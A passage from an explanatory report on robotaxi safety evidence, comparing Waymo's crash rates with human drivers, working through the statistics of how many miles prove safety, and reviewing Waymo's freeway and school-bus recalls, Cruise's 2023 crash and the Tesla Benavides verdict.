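| Unreported crashes | Increases the human count | Leaves out Waymo's minor crashes |
| Human benchmark | Weighted by where Waymo drives | Regional crash records and mileage |
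| Reduction | 82% | 68%, or 81% for injury crashes |

The choice of outcome seems to explain much of the gap, since the two results for injury crashes are almost identical. Waymo's cars may avoid serious crashes better than minor ones. Another driver can bump a careful robotaxi in slow traffic and may do enough damage for a police report without hurting anyone.

The two corrections for unreported crashes would give the same answer if both were perfect. Suppose human drivers have 10 injury crashes and report 6.8 of them, while a driverless fleet has 2 over the same distance. Waymo's method compares 2 with 10. If a person would have reported 68% of the fleet's crashes, the IIHS method compares 1.36 with 6.8. Both methods give 80% fewer injury crashes for the fleet.

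The 68% reduction that IIHS found for Waymo is probably somewhat low, because real drivers are less conscientious about reporting crashes than the reasonable person in the study. IIHS notes that many drivers avoid reporting a crash because their insurance premiums might rise. If drivers reported only 80% of the crashes that the researchers would have counted, the true human rate would be about 5.1 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 75%.

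The periods overlap, but more than 80% of the miles in Waymo's figures were driven after those in the IIHS study. Waymo has changed its software since then, so the later record could be better because the cars improved. The methods also differ, so the two headline figures aren't enough to tell whether the cars did improve.

Much of the difference comes from San Francisco. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, IIHS found slightly larger reductions than Waymo did, even though it included crashes without injuries. In San Francisco, IIHS found a 35% reduction, while Waymo found 90%. Waymo's cars may do much of their driving in the busiest neighbourhoods, where people crash more often, and only Waymo's benchmark is weighted by neighbourhood. Police in San Francisco may also record fewer minor crashes than police elsewhere, which would make human drivers there look safer in the IIHS data. Running the IIHS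 method on injury crashes in San Francisco alone would help separate these explanations.

### Can a company judge its own cars?

Waymo chose the methods, reported the crashes and counted the miles itself. In its defense, it says that it published its benchmarks before applying them, that journals have reviewed its methods, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The data includes the federal report number for each crash.

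These are good answers to the suspicion that Waymo miscalculated, but they don't rule out missing crashes or overstated mileage. The IIHS study is only partly independent, because it used the same crash reports and Waymo's mileage. But Waymo's cars would be no safer than human drivers only if the cars had driven 48 million miles instead of 271 million, or if Waymo had left out more than 800 injury crashes. California's new mileage reports and insurance claims make deception on that scale hard to hide.

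Combining data from all software versions is a more serious weakness. Suppose Waymo's cars had 0.6 injury crashes per million miles for the first 250 million miles, and a bad update then raised the rate to 1.5 for the remaining 21.3 million. They would have 150 crashes before the update and about 32 after it. The total would still be 182 and the average still 0.67, even though the current software's crash rate was two and a half times the old rate. Waymo says that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part for reliable conclusions. But with more than 180 injury crashes, it could at least publish a separate rate for the most recent year.

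### Is the average driver the right standard?

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman objects that the human average includes drunk drivers, inexperienced teenagers and cars more than 20 years old. So, as in Tesla's comparison, some of the advantage may come from newer cars and not the driving system. He also imagines a city where every car drives like a typical 18-year-old. No single defect would justify a recall, but the roads could be more dangerous than they are now, because most drivers today are older and often compensate for young drivers' mistakes.

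Waymo replies that the human average is the right standard for measuring how its cars change safety on existing roads. A crash rate for sober drivers would also be hard to calculate, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober. In simulations, however, Waymo compares its system with an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger.

Comparing Waymo with safer drivers than the average would reduce its advantage but might not remove it. If sober, attentive people in new cars had half as many injury crashes as average drivers, their rate would be about 1.9 per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have 64% fewer. To match Waymo, these drivers would need less than a fifth of the average rate. The right standard depends on the decision. A city considering a robotaxi service should compare it with the drivers it would replace, while an engineer looking for avoidable crashes should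 compare it with a very good driver.

### Empty cars and missing freeways

Waymo's cars often drive empty on the way to a passenger or a charging station. The injury comparison is somewhat too favourable to Waymo because these cars have no occupants to injure. The company points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anybody is in the car, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. Empty cars therefore can't explain most of the difference in injury rates.

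Leaving freeways out of the benchmark is fair for a service that drives on city streets. Suppose human drivers have 5 crashes per million miles on streets and 1 on freeways, and drive the same number of miles on each. Their average is 3, but a fleet that drives only on streets should be compared with the 5. The result doesn't cover freeways, where crashes happen at higher speeds. Waymo says its freeway mileage is still too limited for a separate comparison. If it counted freeway miles in its own total but not in the benchmark, its cars would look safer than they are.

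### Who gets hurt

Total road deaths can fall while the risk to one group rises. Koopman imagines that driverless cars cut US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a car that was speeding and had run a red light. He doesn't expect this, but argues that the public would rightly reject such cars despite the lives saved. In a milder version, passengers never die but pedestrian deaths triple from their 2022 level of 7,522. Total deaths would still fall by more than 40%, but the additional pedestrian deaths would be among people who may never ride in a robotaxi.

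Waymo's figures show no such shift towards people outside cars. Injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. The figures do not show whether children, wheelchair users or road workers benefited equally, and some of these groups are so small that even a large increase in risk could go undetected for years.

Crash rates also miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anybody, such as driving past a stopped school bus or blocking a fire engine. Koopman therefore wants robotaxis to be at least as safe as human drivers on average, and also to obey traffic laws, drive defensively and not increase the danger to any identifiable group. A good result on one requirement could not make up for failing another. This would prevent the trade-offs he worries about, but somebody would have to decide how to define the groups and how much evidence of increased danger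 is enough, because with enough groups, one will look worse off by chance.

Koopman's list includes the total harm from transport as well as the harm per mile, because cheap robotaxis could lead people to travel more or give up buses and trains. Waymo answers that its cars would cause a net increase in crashes only if they increased total driving by more than 80%, but this is a miscalculation. The effect on crashes depends on how many robotaxi miles replace human driving. At Waymo's rates, one human-driven mile carries as much risk of an injury crash as 5.6 robotaxi miles, so total injury crashes fall if at least 18% of robotaxi miles replace miles that a person would have driven. If every robotaxi trip replaced a walk or a train journey, even a small service would add crashes.

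## How many miles it takes to show that a system is safe

Waymo's cars have had enough injury crashes for a reliable comparison with human drivers, but very few fatal ones. Americans drive about 91 million miles for every road death, so a company's cars can drive many millions of miles without a death and the company will still know little about how deadly its system is.

### The rule of three

Because deaths happen at random, a system that averages one death per million miles, about 90 times the human rate, has a 37% chance of driving 1 million miles without one. The chance falls to 14% for 2 million miles and 5% for 3 million. A company that has driven 3 million miles without a death can therefore be fairly confident that its system is not this dangerous.

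The same reasoning works for any rate. If the probability of a death in each mile is p, then:

chance of no deaths in n miles = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This chance falls to 5% when pn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. So if a system has driven n miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on its death rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The true rate may be far lower.

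NHTSA (2026) estimates that the United States had 1.10 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. Dividing 3 by the 2025 rate gives 273 million miles without a death. Other death rates change this distance a little. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would require 303 million miles. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12, which would require 268 million.

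The argument became well known through *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for RAND, a US research institute. They used the 2013 rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Google's fleet then had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

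The required distance has hardly changed since then, but fleets are much larger. Waymo had recorded 170.7 million driverless miles in four areas by December 2025, and its cars added about 92 million in the same areas in the next six months. At that pace, 275 million miles would take a year and a half. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among engineers, asked why RAND had assumed only 100 cars, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a company can run a fleet that size only after it has released the system, so those miles couldn't show that the system is safe before its release.

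Even a system safer than human drivers can fail to go 273 million miles without a death. A system exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and has only a 5% chance of having none. That chance is 9% for a system that is 20% safer and 74% for one that is 90% safer. Each death increases the distance a company must drive before it can rule out, with the same confidence, a rate as high as 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles.

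| Deaths so far | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million |
| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |
| 3 | 705 million |
| 5 | 956 million |
| 10 | 1.5 billion |

### Why small improvements take so many miles

Suppose human drivers would have H deaths over some distance, and a system is safer by a fraction A, so it averages (1 − A) × H deaths over the same distance. The difference is A × H. Chance makes the system's count vary by roughly the square root of its average, so the difference has to be several times that square root before we can be confident that the system is safer.

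Kalra and Paddock required the gap to be 2.49 times the square root. Of this, 1.645 limits to 5% the risk of declaring a system safer when it isn't. The other 0.842 gives a system that really is safer an 80% chance of passing. Solving for H gives:

H = 6.19 × (1 − A) ÷ A²

Because A is squared, halving the improvement roughly quadruples the distance required. The last column of the table below uses Waymo's pace in the first half of 2026, about 184 million miles a year.

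| True improvement | Deaths human drivers would have | Miles needed | Years at Waymo's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 1.1 billion | 6 |
| 20% | 124 | 11 billion | 61 |
| 10% | 557 | 51 billion | 275 |
| 5% | 2,350 | 214 billion | 1,160 |

Without the 80% requirement, showing a 20% improvement takes about 5 billion miles, but a system that really is 20% safer then has only an even chance of passing.

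These distances are optimistic because the formula treats the human death rate as known and constant. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars got better. A company that needed 61 years to show a 20% improvement over today's drivers would be comparing its system with an outdated death rate.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same test is practical for them. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 20% improvement in reported injuries would take 161 million miles, and Waymo has driven more than that.

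### Waymo's serious crashes

Waymo's figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death in 271.3 million miles, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance. With a count of 3, the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from 0.62 to 8.8 crashes. If the true average were 8.8, a count of 3 or lower would happen only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.62, a count of 3 or higher would be equally unlikely. These two averages are about 1% and 15% of the human figure, so the reduction is between 85% and 99%.

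Waymo's count of serious crashes may be too low. The company relies on police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. The percentages it publishes for each city imply one serious crash in the Phoenix area, two in San Francisco and none elsewhere. News coverage seems to account for all three, describing two serious crashes in San Francisco and a death in Tempe, which is in the Phoenix area. But The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report of another crash in the Phoenix area. In June 2026 an SUV driver in Scottsdale went to hospital with serious injuries after running into a Waymo car that was waiting at a red light.

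At least one of the two Phoenix-area crashes therefore seems to be missing from the count, perhaps because Waymo was still waiting for the police report. The reduction would be between 82% and 98% with 4 crashes, and between 77% and 96% with 6. A few missing reports would therefore not overturn the result.

### What the deaths can show

At least three fatal crashes have involved Waymo's driverless cars. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, reports that in January 2025 a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reports that the Waymo was stopped at a red light.

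In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo. According to the company's crash report to NHTSA, another car then struck the motorcyclist on the road and drove away. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* quotes Brad Templeton, a former Waymo adviser, as calling Waymo "apparently not at fault".

The third death happened in Dallas in August 2026, after the period covered by Waymo's figures and in a city outside its comparison. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that another car hit a pedestrian and threw him into the path of an empty Waymo.

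Two deaths in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles, a third below the national rate. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.09 to 2.7, or from less than a tenth of the national rate to more than twice it.

The national rate is also a poor match for Waymo's record. It counts people killed, while Waymo's record counts fatal crashes involving its cars, and many fatal crashes involve more than one vehicle. If the average fatal crash involved 1.5 vehicles and killed one person, human-driven cars would have been in about 4.5 fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would still be in two or fewer about 17% of the time. The national rate also covers freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

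Leaving out crashes that other people started doesn't settle the question either. If Waymo's cars started none of the fatal crashes in their 271.3 million miles, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.1 per 100 million miles on the rate at which they start them. If bad driving starts every fatal crash, human drivers start about one for every death, so their rate is also about 1.1. Even the reading most favorable to Waymo therefore only just shows that its cars do no worse than human drivers.

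Koopman objects to sorting crashes by blame at all, and would instead ask whether the car did everything reasonable to avoid the crash. A car waiting at a red light can do little to avoid a Tesla going 95 mph, but the question is worth asking about the Tempe crash, in which the motorcycle hit the Waymo from behind.

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare its rate of fatal crashes with that of human drivers. It has published benchmarks for fatal crashes in advance and plans to make the comparison once it has enough mileage to detect a difference. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Zipper, 2026) argues that nobody knows yet. That is right about deaths, but hard to defend for injury crashes in the cities where Waymo has driven most.

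### When old miles stop counting

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. Koopman points out that any change to a car's equipment, its software or the area it serves can make its past record a worse guide to the future. Waymo changes all three. In May 2026 it recalled 3,791 driving systems from two hardware generations, according to NHTSA (2026), so its fleet mixes old and new equipment. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash* describes a July 2026 crash in Las Vegas that caused serious injuries, in which an SUV hit a newer Waymo model from behind. Waymo's comparison with human drivers doesn't include Las Vegas or that period.

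When a company starts driving in a new city, it has almost no safety evidence from that city. In September 2025 Waymo (2025) left Atlanta and Mountain View out of its comparison because its cars had driven too few miles there. Freeways are a bigger change because speeds are higher and different types of crash are common. A hundred million miles on city streets show that the car can see and brake, but they don't show how well it merges at 65 mph. Lin and colleagues would call this a domain mismatch.

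Suppose Waymo had installed a major software update on 1 January 2026 and only the miles driven since then counted. The evidence would shrink as follows, assuming Waymo's average crash rates and an unchanged injury rate of 0.67 per million miles. The last row is for an update installed a month before the end of the period. The death column is based on zero deaths.

| Miles that count | Reduction in injury crashes | Highest death rate not ruled out, per 100 million miles |
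|---|---|---|
| All 271.3 million | 79% to 85% | 1.1 |
| 92 million (six months) | 77% to 86% | 3.3 |
| 15 million (one month) | 68% to 92% | 20 |

One month of driving is enough to show that the updated cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But one month without a death could not rule out a death rate 18 times the national rate, and six months without a death could not rule out three times the national rate.

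The same difference affects how soon a company would notice a bad update. If an update doubled the injury rate, Waymo would have about 20 injury crashes in a month instead of 10, which the company should notice quickly. If the fleet's death rate were a tenth of the human rate and an update doubled it, the fleet would go from one death every five years to one every two and a half years.

Most updates change only part of the system, so discarding all earlier miles after each one would be too strict. Waymo argues that recent miles already make up most of its totals, and that it tests each release separately before using it. Giving old miles partial weight is a reasonable compromise. If the miles before January counted half, the example would have about 177 million effective miles, compared with 92 million if they were discarded. But choosing the weight means judging how much the update changed,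 and outsiders can't check that judgement without knowing what the update did.

### Events that can stand in for crashes

Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing road testing with other methods, including simulation and scenario tests. Companies can also count events that are more common than injuries, such as hard braking and near misses. Suppose a company's fleet has 1,000 near misses for every injury crash. The company can measure the near-miss rate precisely within weeks, but it needs to know that ratio to estimate the injury rate, and the ratio may be different for another driving system.

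By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a company has to drive until it has observed 96 injury crashes to estimate its injury rate to within 20%. It needs about as many to estimate the ratio of near misses to injuries equally well, and by then it can estimate the injury rate directly. Counting near misses therefore saves miles only if a ratio measured on earlier software, other companies' cars or human drivers also holds for the company's current software.

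Waymo's figures can be used to test how well such ratios carry over from human drivers to automated cars, by predicting serious crashes from airbag crashes. Human drivers would have had about 436 airbag crashes and 58 serious crashes over Waymo's mileage, or 13 serious crashes per 100 airbag crashes. Waymo's cars had about 79 airbag crashes, which at the human ratio would mean 10 or 11 serious ones. They had 3. If the human ratio applied, chance would produce a count that low less than 1% of the time, or about 10% of the time if missing police reports raised the count to 6. The human ratio probably exaggerates the danger of Waymo's cars, but it could make another system look safer than it is.

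Hard braking is easy to count, but fewer hard stops can mean either smoother driving or a failure to react. Uber's software never braked hard before the fatal crash in Tempe, so California's new definition would probably not have counted the crash as a hard-braking event, though it would have counted a car that stopped just in time. California's reports can't show how well hard braking predicts injuries in robotaxi services, because companies have to file them only for test driving. A useful validation would compare each fleet's hard-braking rate with its later injury rate on the same roads, and check whether the relationship still held after a software update.

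In Waymo's 2020 study of supervised driving around Phoenix, 8 real and simulated contacts were hard enough to set off an airbag, or 1.3 per million miles. Waymo now reports 0.30 per million miles for its driverless cars in the Phoenix area. Chance alone can't explain the gap, since 8 crashes are compatible with a rate of 0.56 to 2.6 per million miles. Better software, different streets and pessimistic assumptions in the simulations could each explain part of it, so the comparison is not a clean test of predicting crash rates from near misses. But it shows that such a prediction can be about four times the rate reported a few years later.

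The types of crash differed too. Crossing or turning vehicles accounted for 14 of the 29 simulated contacts in the 2020 study, but junction crashes make up only 8% of the injury crashes in Waymo's driverless record. Rear-end contacts were 2 of the 29, compared with almost half of the later injury crashes. A company that treated every near miss as equally likely to become an injury would therefore have focused too much on junction crashes and too little on rear-end ones.

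In a scenario test, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and simulated them with its own system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

The driverless record is roughly consistent with these results. Waymo's cars in the Phoenix area had one crash with a serious injury or death where human drivers would have had between 9 and 10, a reduction of about 90%. Because this estimate is based on a single crash, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 41% to almost 100%. The test also includes only situations in which people had crashed, so a system could pass all of them and still crash in situations where people rarely do, as Uber's did in Tempe.

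**Simulation weighted towards danger.** Engineers can skip uneventful driving by simulating only dangerous situations and then correcting for how rare they are. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once per 100,000 miles, and the system crashes in 2% of simulated cut-ins. The crash rate from cut-ins is then:

(1 ÷ 100,000) × 0.02 = 1 crash per 5 million miles

Estimating that rate to within 20% takes about 96 crashes, which means 4,800 simulated cut-ins. On the road it would take 480 million miles.

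This method requires far fewer miles, but its estimate is accurate only if its inputs are. If dangerous cut-ins are three times as common as assumed, the crashes they cause will be too. If the simulated drivers brake sooner than real ones, the 2% is too low. The estimate also leaves out any danger that the engineers didn't think to simulate.

A company can check such a simulation by comparing its predictions with what happens on the road. If the simulation predicts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, checking that rate to within 20% takes about 143 million miles, or roughly nine months of Waymo's driving. Death rates are much harder to check. If a simulation predicted a death rate one-tenth of the human rate and the true rate were twice the prediction, Waymo would need about 40 years at its present mileage to have a good chance of detecting the error.

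## Fixing failures found on public roads, and what they cost the company

A company can start repairing a failure long before it has driven enough miles to measure a crash rate, because one car driving into a closed lane shows that something is wrong. Showing that the repair worked is harder, since most failures are rare even before the repair.

### The repair cycle

A typical repair goes through these steps:

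1. Somebody notices the failure. It may be the company's own monitoring staff, a passenger, the police or a stranger with a phone.
2. Engineers search the logs for similar situations, including those the cars handled correctly, to estimate how often the failure happens.
3. They replay the recorded scenes until the software makes the same mistake in simulation.
4. They change the software, or restrict where and when the cars drive.
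5. They test the new version on the old failures and on ordinary driving, to check that nothing else got worse.
6. They release it to a few cars, then to the rest.
7. They watch for the failure to recur.

Checking ordinary driving is essential because many fixes trade one error for another. Suppose a fleet drives a million freeway miles a month and enters 10 closed lanes. Engineers change the software to treat a lane as closed on less evidence. Entries fall to 2 a month, but needless slowdowns in open lanes rise from 10 to 100. If 1% of entries and 0.1% of needless slowdowns lead to a crash, the expected number of crashes rises from 0.11 to 0.12 a month, even though the cars enter 80% fewer closed lanes.

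To watch for recurrence, the company also has to count the closed lanes that its cars avoided. If the cars used to enter one in every 200 closed lanes they met, then by the rule of three they must meet 600 without entering any before the company can be 95% confident that the rate has fallen. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is at least ten times lower takes 6,000 closures without an entry. At 50 closures a night, the first test takes 12 nights and the second takes four months. Ten cars that pass the same closure don't count as ten independent tests, because they run the same software and detect the same cones.

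### Two freeway fixes in spring 2026

Waymo went through this cycle three times in 2026 because its cars kept driving into closed freeway lanes. The company described the first two rounds to NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

On 11 April, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp into a planned construction zone. Five more cars did so on 19 April. The company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events the next day. The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had taken operational measures, including steps to improve awareness of closures.

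On 18 May, seven cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, this time by driving between the cones. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. A car that swerves through a line of cones to avoid a slow lorry, for example, may have detected the cones, so a list of planned closures would not prevent that mistake.

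The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May until engineers had found and dealt with the causes. Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 cars. A recall is a formal notice that a product has a safety defect. Waymo owns all the cars and can correct the defect with new software, so they don't necessarily have to go to a garage.

The first version of the notice, which NHTSA received on 17 June, described the remedy only in general terms, but the amended version of 2 July gives the details. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Slowing down reduces the danger even if the car has missed the cones. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote staff do more for a car that had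 entered one.

Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June. Every driverless car had the software by 29 June, six weeks after the Bay Area entries.

The 13 entries took place on only three days, so they may represent only a few separate failures.

### The third fix and California's ban

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to the company's next recall notice, as reported by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. By 1 October, freeway service had been back for 98 days. If no car entered a closed lane in those 98 days, the June fix would have looked like a success. But if days with such entries had previously come once every two months on average, there was about a 20% chance of going 98 days without one even with no fix.

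On 6 November, Waymo updated the software again to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered lanes that road crews had closed with cones.

They are probably the three cars that, according to the California DMV, entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* places that event in the week after the update, but Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates it to 5 November, the day before the update. If Potter is right, the update could not have affected the Burlingame entries, though the three entries on 9 November are still evidence against it.

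In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove on the shoulder. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". It announced the ban six days later (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

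The department will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its corrections work. According to Potter, the department wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. The DMV has set no timetable. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the ban doesn't apply.

Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 24 times in seven months, and more entries followed each of the three fixes. Waymo called these "largely isolated incidents", which is too generous, though they were presumably very rare as a share of freeway trips.

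The new recall, which Waymo filed on 19 November, covers 4,488 cars with fifth- or sixth-generation driving systems, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The June recall covered only fifth-generation cars that could drive on freeways without a driver, which explains why press reports give two totals. If fifth-generation cars made most of the later entries, the June fix failed on the cars it was designed for, but if sixth-generation cars made most of them, the newer system may have brought the problem back.

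This time Waymo had no finished remedy, so it kept driverless cars off freeways in the meantime. It had also taken temporary steps for its flood recall in May. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix.

Shrinking the operating domain is the most reliable fix a company can make quickly. But driverless cars that stay off freeways provide no evidence about whether new freeway software works. Waymo still tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, but it would have to replay their takeovers to find out how often the car would otherwise have entered a closed lane.

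### Dangerous driving without a crash

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the entries in October and November, and its June notice mentions none. All 24 entries are therefore absent from its crash rate. California's regular reports on commercial driverless services would also omit most of them, because those reports cover only crashes, stuck cars and mileage.

The lack of collisions is only weak evidence that the entries were harmless. If each entry independently had a 2% chance of ending in a collision with a worker or a machine, the chance of no collisions in 24 entries would be 62%. Even a 12% chance per entry would be just compatible with the record, since it would leave about a 5% chance of no collisions.

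### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped correctly but set off again too early. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

A long-standing feature kept the cars from blocking public buses, school buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on to clear the road. Engineers could easily have missed that the change made the older feature dangerous if they tested only whether the new predictions were more accurate.

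Waymo's monitoring staff found the first known case of the fault on 22 September, soon after the broad release of the software. In October, engineers investigated why cars were passing stopped school buses at a higher rate and identified the cause. The Field Safety Committee decided on 30 October not to wait for the next regular release. Waymo installed the fix in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first case. Its recall notice of 10 December covered 3,067 cars, all of which already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

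A week after the fix was complete, an NHTSA official emailed Waymo about 19 incidents that Austin's school district had documented (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The official also asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. The 19 incidents may not all have had the same cause, but this one district had recorded more incidents than the total number of citations Waymo had connected with the fault.

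In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to assess whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

That doesn't prove the fix was useless, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months and the period after the fix was much longer. Suppose there were 40 incidents in those two months and 60 in the next ten. Then 60% of the incidents came after the fix, but the monthly number fell from 20 to 6, which would still be a serious problem. Calculating the real change requires the dates of the incidents and the number of stopped school buses the cars met. NHTSA has not disclosed even the total number of incidents, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents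 It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out.

Waymo says it has had no citations for passing school buses since March. This is encouraging, but citations depend on the police or a camera catching the car, and schools close for the summer.

In both the school-bus and freeway cases, different causes can produce the same dangerous behaviour. A car may pass a bus because its software classifies the car as blocking the bus, fails to detect the stop arm, or misidentifies which lanes have to stop. If engineers remove only one cause, there will be fewer incidents, but the other causes will still produce some.

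The timing of Waymo's recalls also varies so much that the word "recall" gives little indication of whether a car is still dangerous.

| Recall | Cars | Remedy when Waymo filed | Known later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Installed in all cars | Most incidents NHTSA identified came after the fix |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Interim limits only | |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Installation had just begun | 11 entries into closed lanes |
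| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Unfinished, freeways switched off | |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | Update completed on 6 November | |

Only one of the two November recalls, the one on manual traffic control, followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car had obeyed a police officer's directions, and then something briefly obstructed the officer.

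### Cruise's crash in October 2023

Companies also learn from the consequences of their failures. The clearest example is Cruise, which got into more trouble for what it told regulators about a crash than for the first impact.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran her over before it stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

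Cruise met regulators the next day. The DMV said Cruise showed it a video ending at the car's first stop, and that the DMV learned about the dragging later from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to play the full video, but connection problems had interfered in some meetings. The employees knew about the dragging but had not pointed it out. Cruise also left it out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

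The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because it considered the cars unsafe and because the company had misrepresented information. Cruise stopped driverless service across the country two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a crash, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned.

Cruise later paid about $2.1 million in total: $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services; $1.5 million to NHTSA; and $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors over a false report. These payments were about 0.02% of the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise when it stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. But General Motors gave commercial reasons for its decision, including growing competition and the cost of expanding,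 so the crash was probably only one cause of the service's end.

The Cruise case also shows why penalties for concealment have to be large. Suppose disclosing a failure costs a company $10 million, and hiding it costs $1 billion if somebody finds out and nothing otherwise. If the chance of discovery is 0.5%, hiding the failure costs $5 million on average, and a company that cared only about money would hide it. At a 2% chance, the average cost is $20 million and disclosure is cheaper. Independent access to logs would raise the chance of discovery, and might deter concealment better than a larger fine.

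### The Benavides verdict

Tesla's largest known bill for a crash involving its driver assistance came more than six years after the crash. In April 2019, a Model S using Autopilot drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver was reaching for his dropped phone. Tesla argued that he was solely to blame, partly because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control.

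On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami set compensation at $129 million and assigned Tesla 33% of the blame, or about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

Punitive damages make up 82% of the total, so most of the award reflects the jury's view of Tesla's conduct rather than the severity of the injuries. If the jury had accepted Tesla's argument about the driver, the death would have cost the company only its legal fees.

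The verdict against Tesla is about 17 times the official US value of preventing one death, $14.2 million. If Tesla paid this much for one death in 17 and nothing for the rest, its average cost per death would equal the official value, so the verdict doesn't show that Tesla pays too much for deaths overall. A company can't estimate its average cost from one verdict, because the next jury might award ten times as much or nothing.

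The trial also depended on data from the car that Tesla had said it could not find. An expert working for the victims recovered the data from the car's computer, and the jury learned more from it about what Autopilot had detected before the crash.

### Insurance claims

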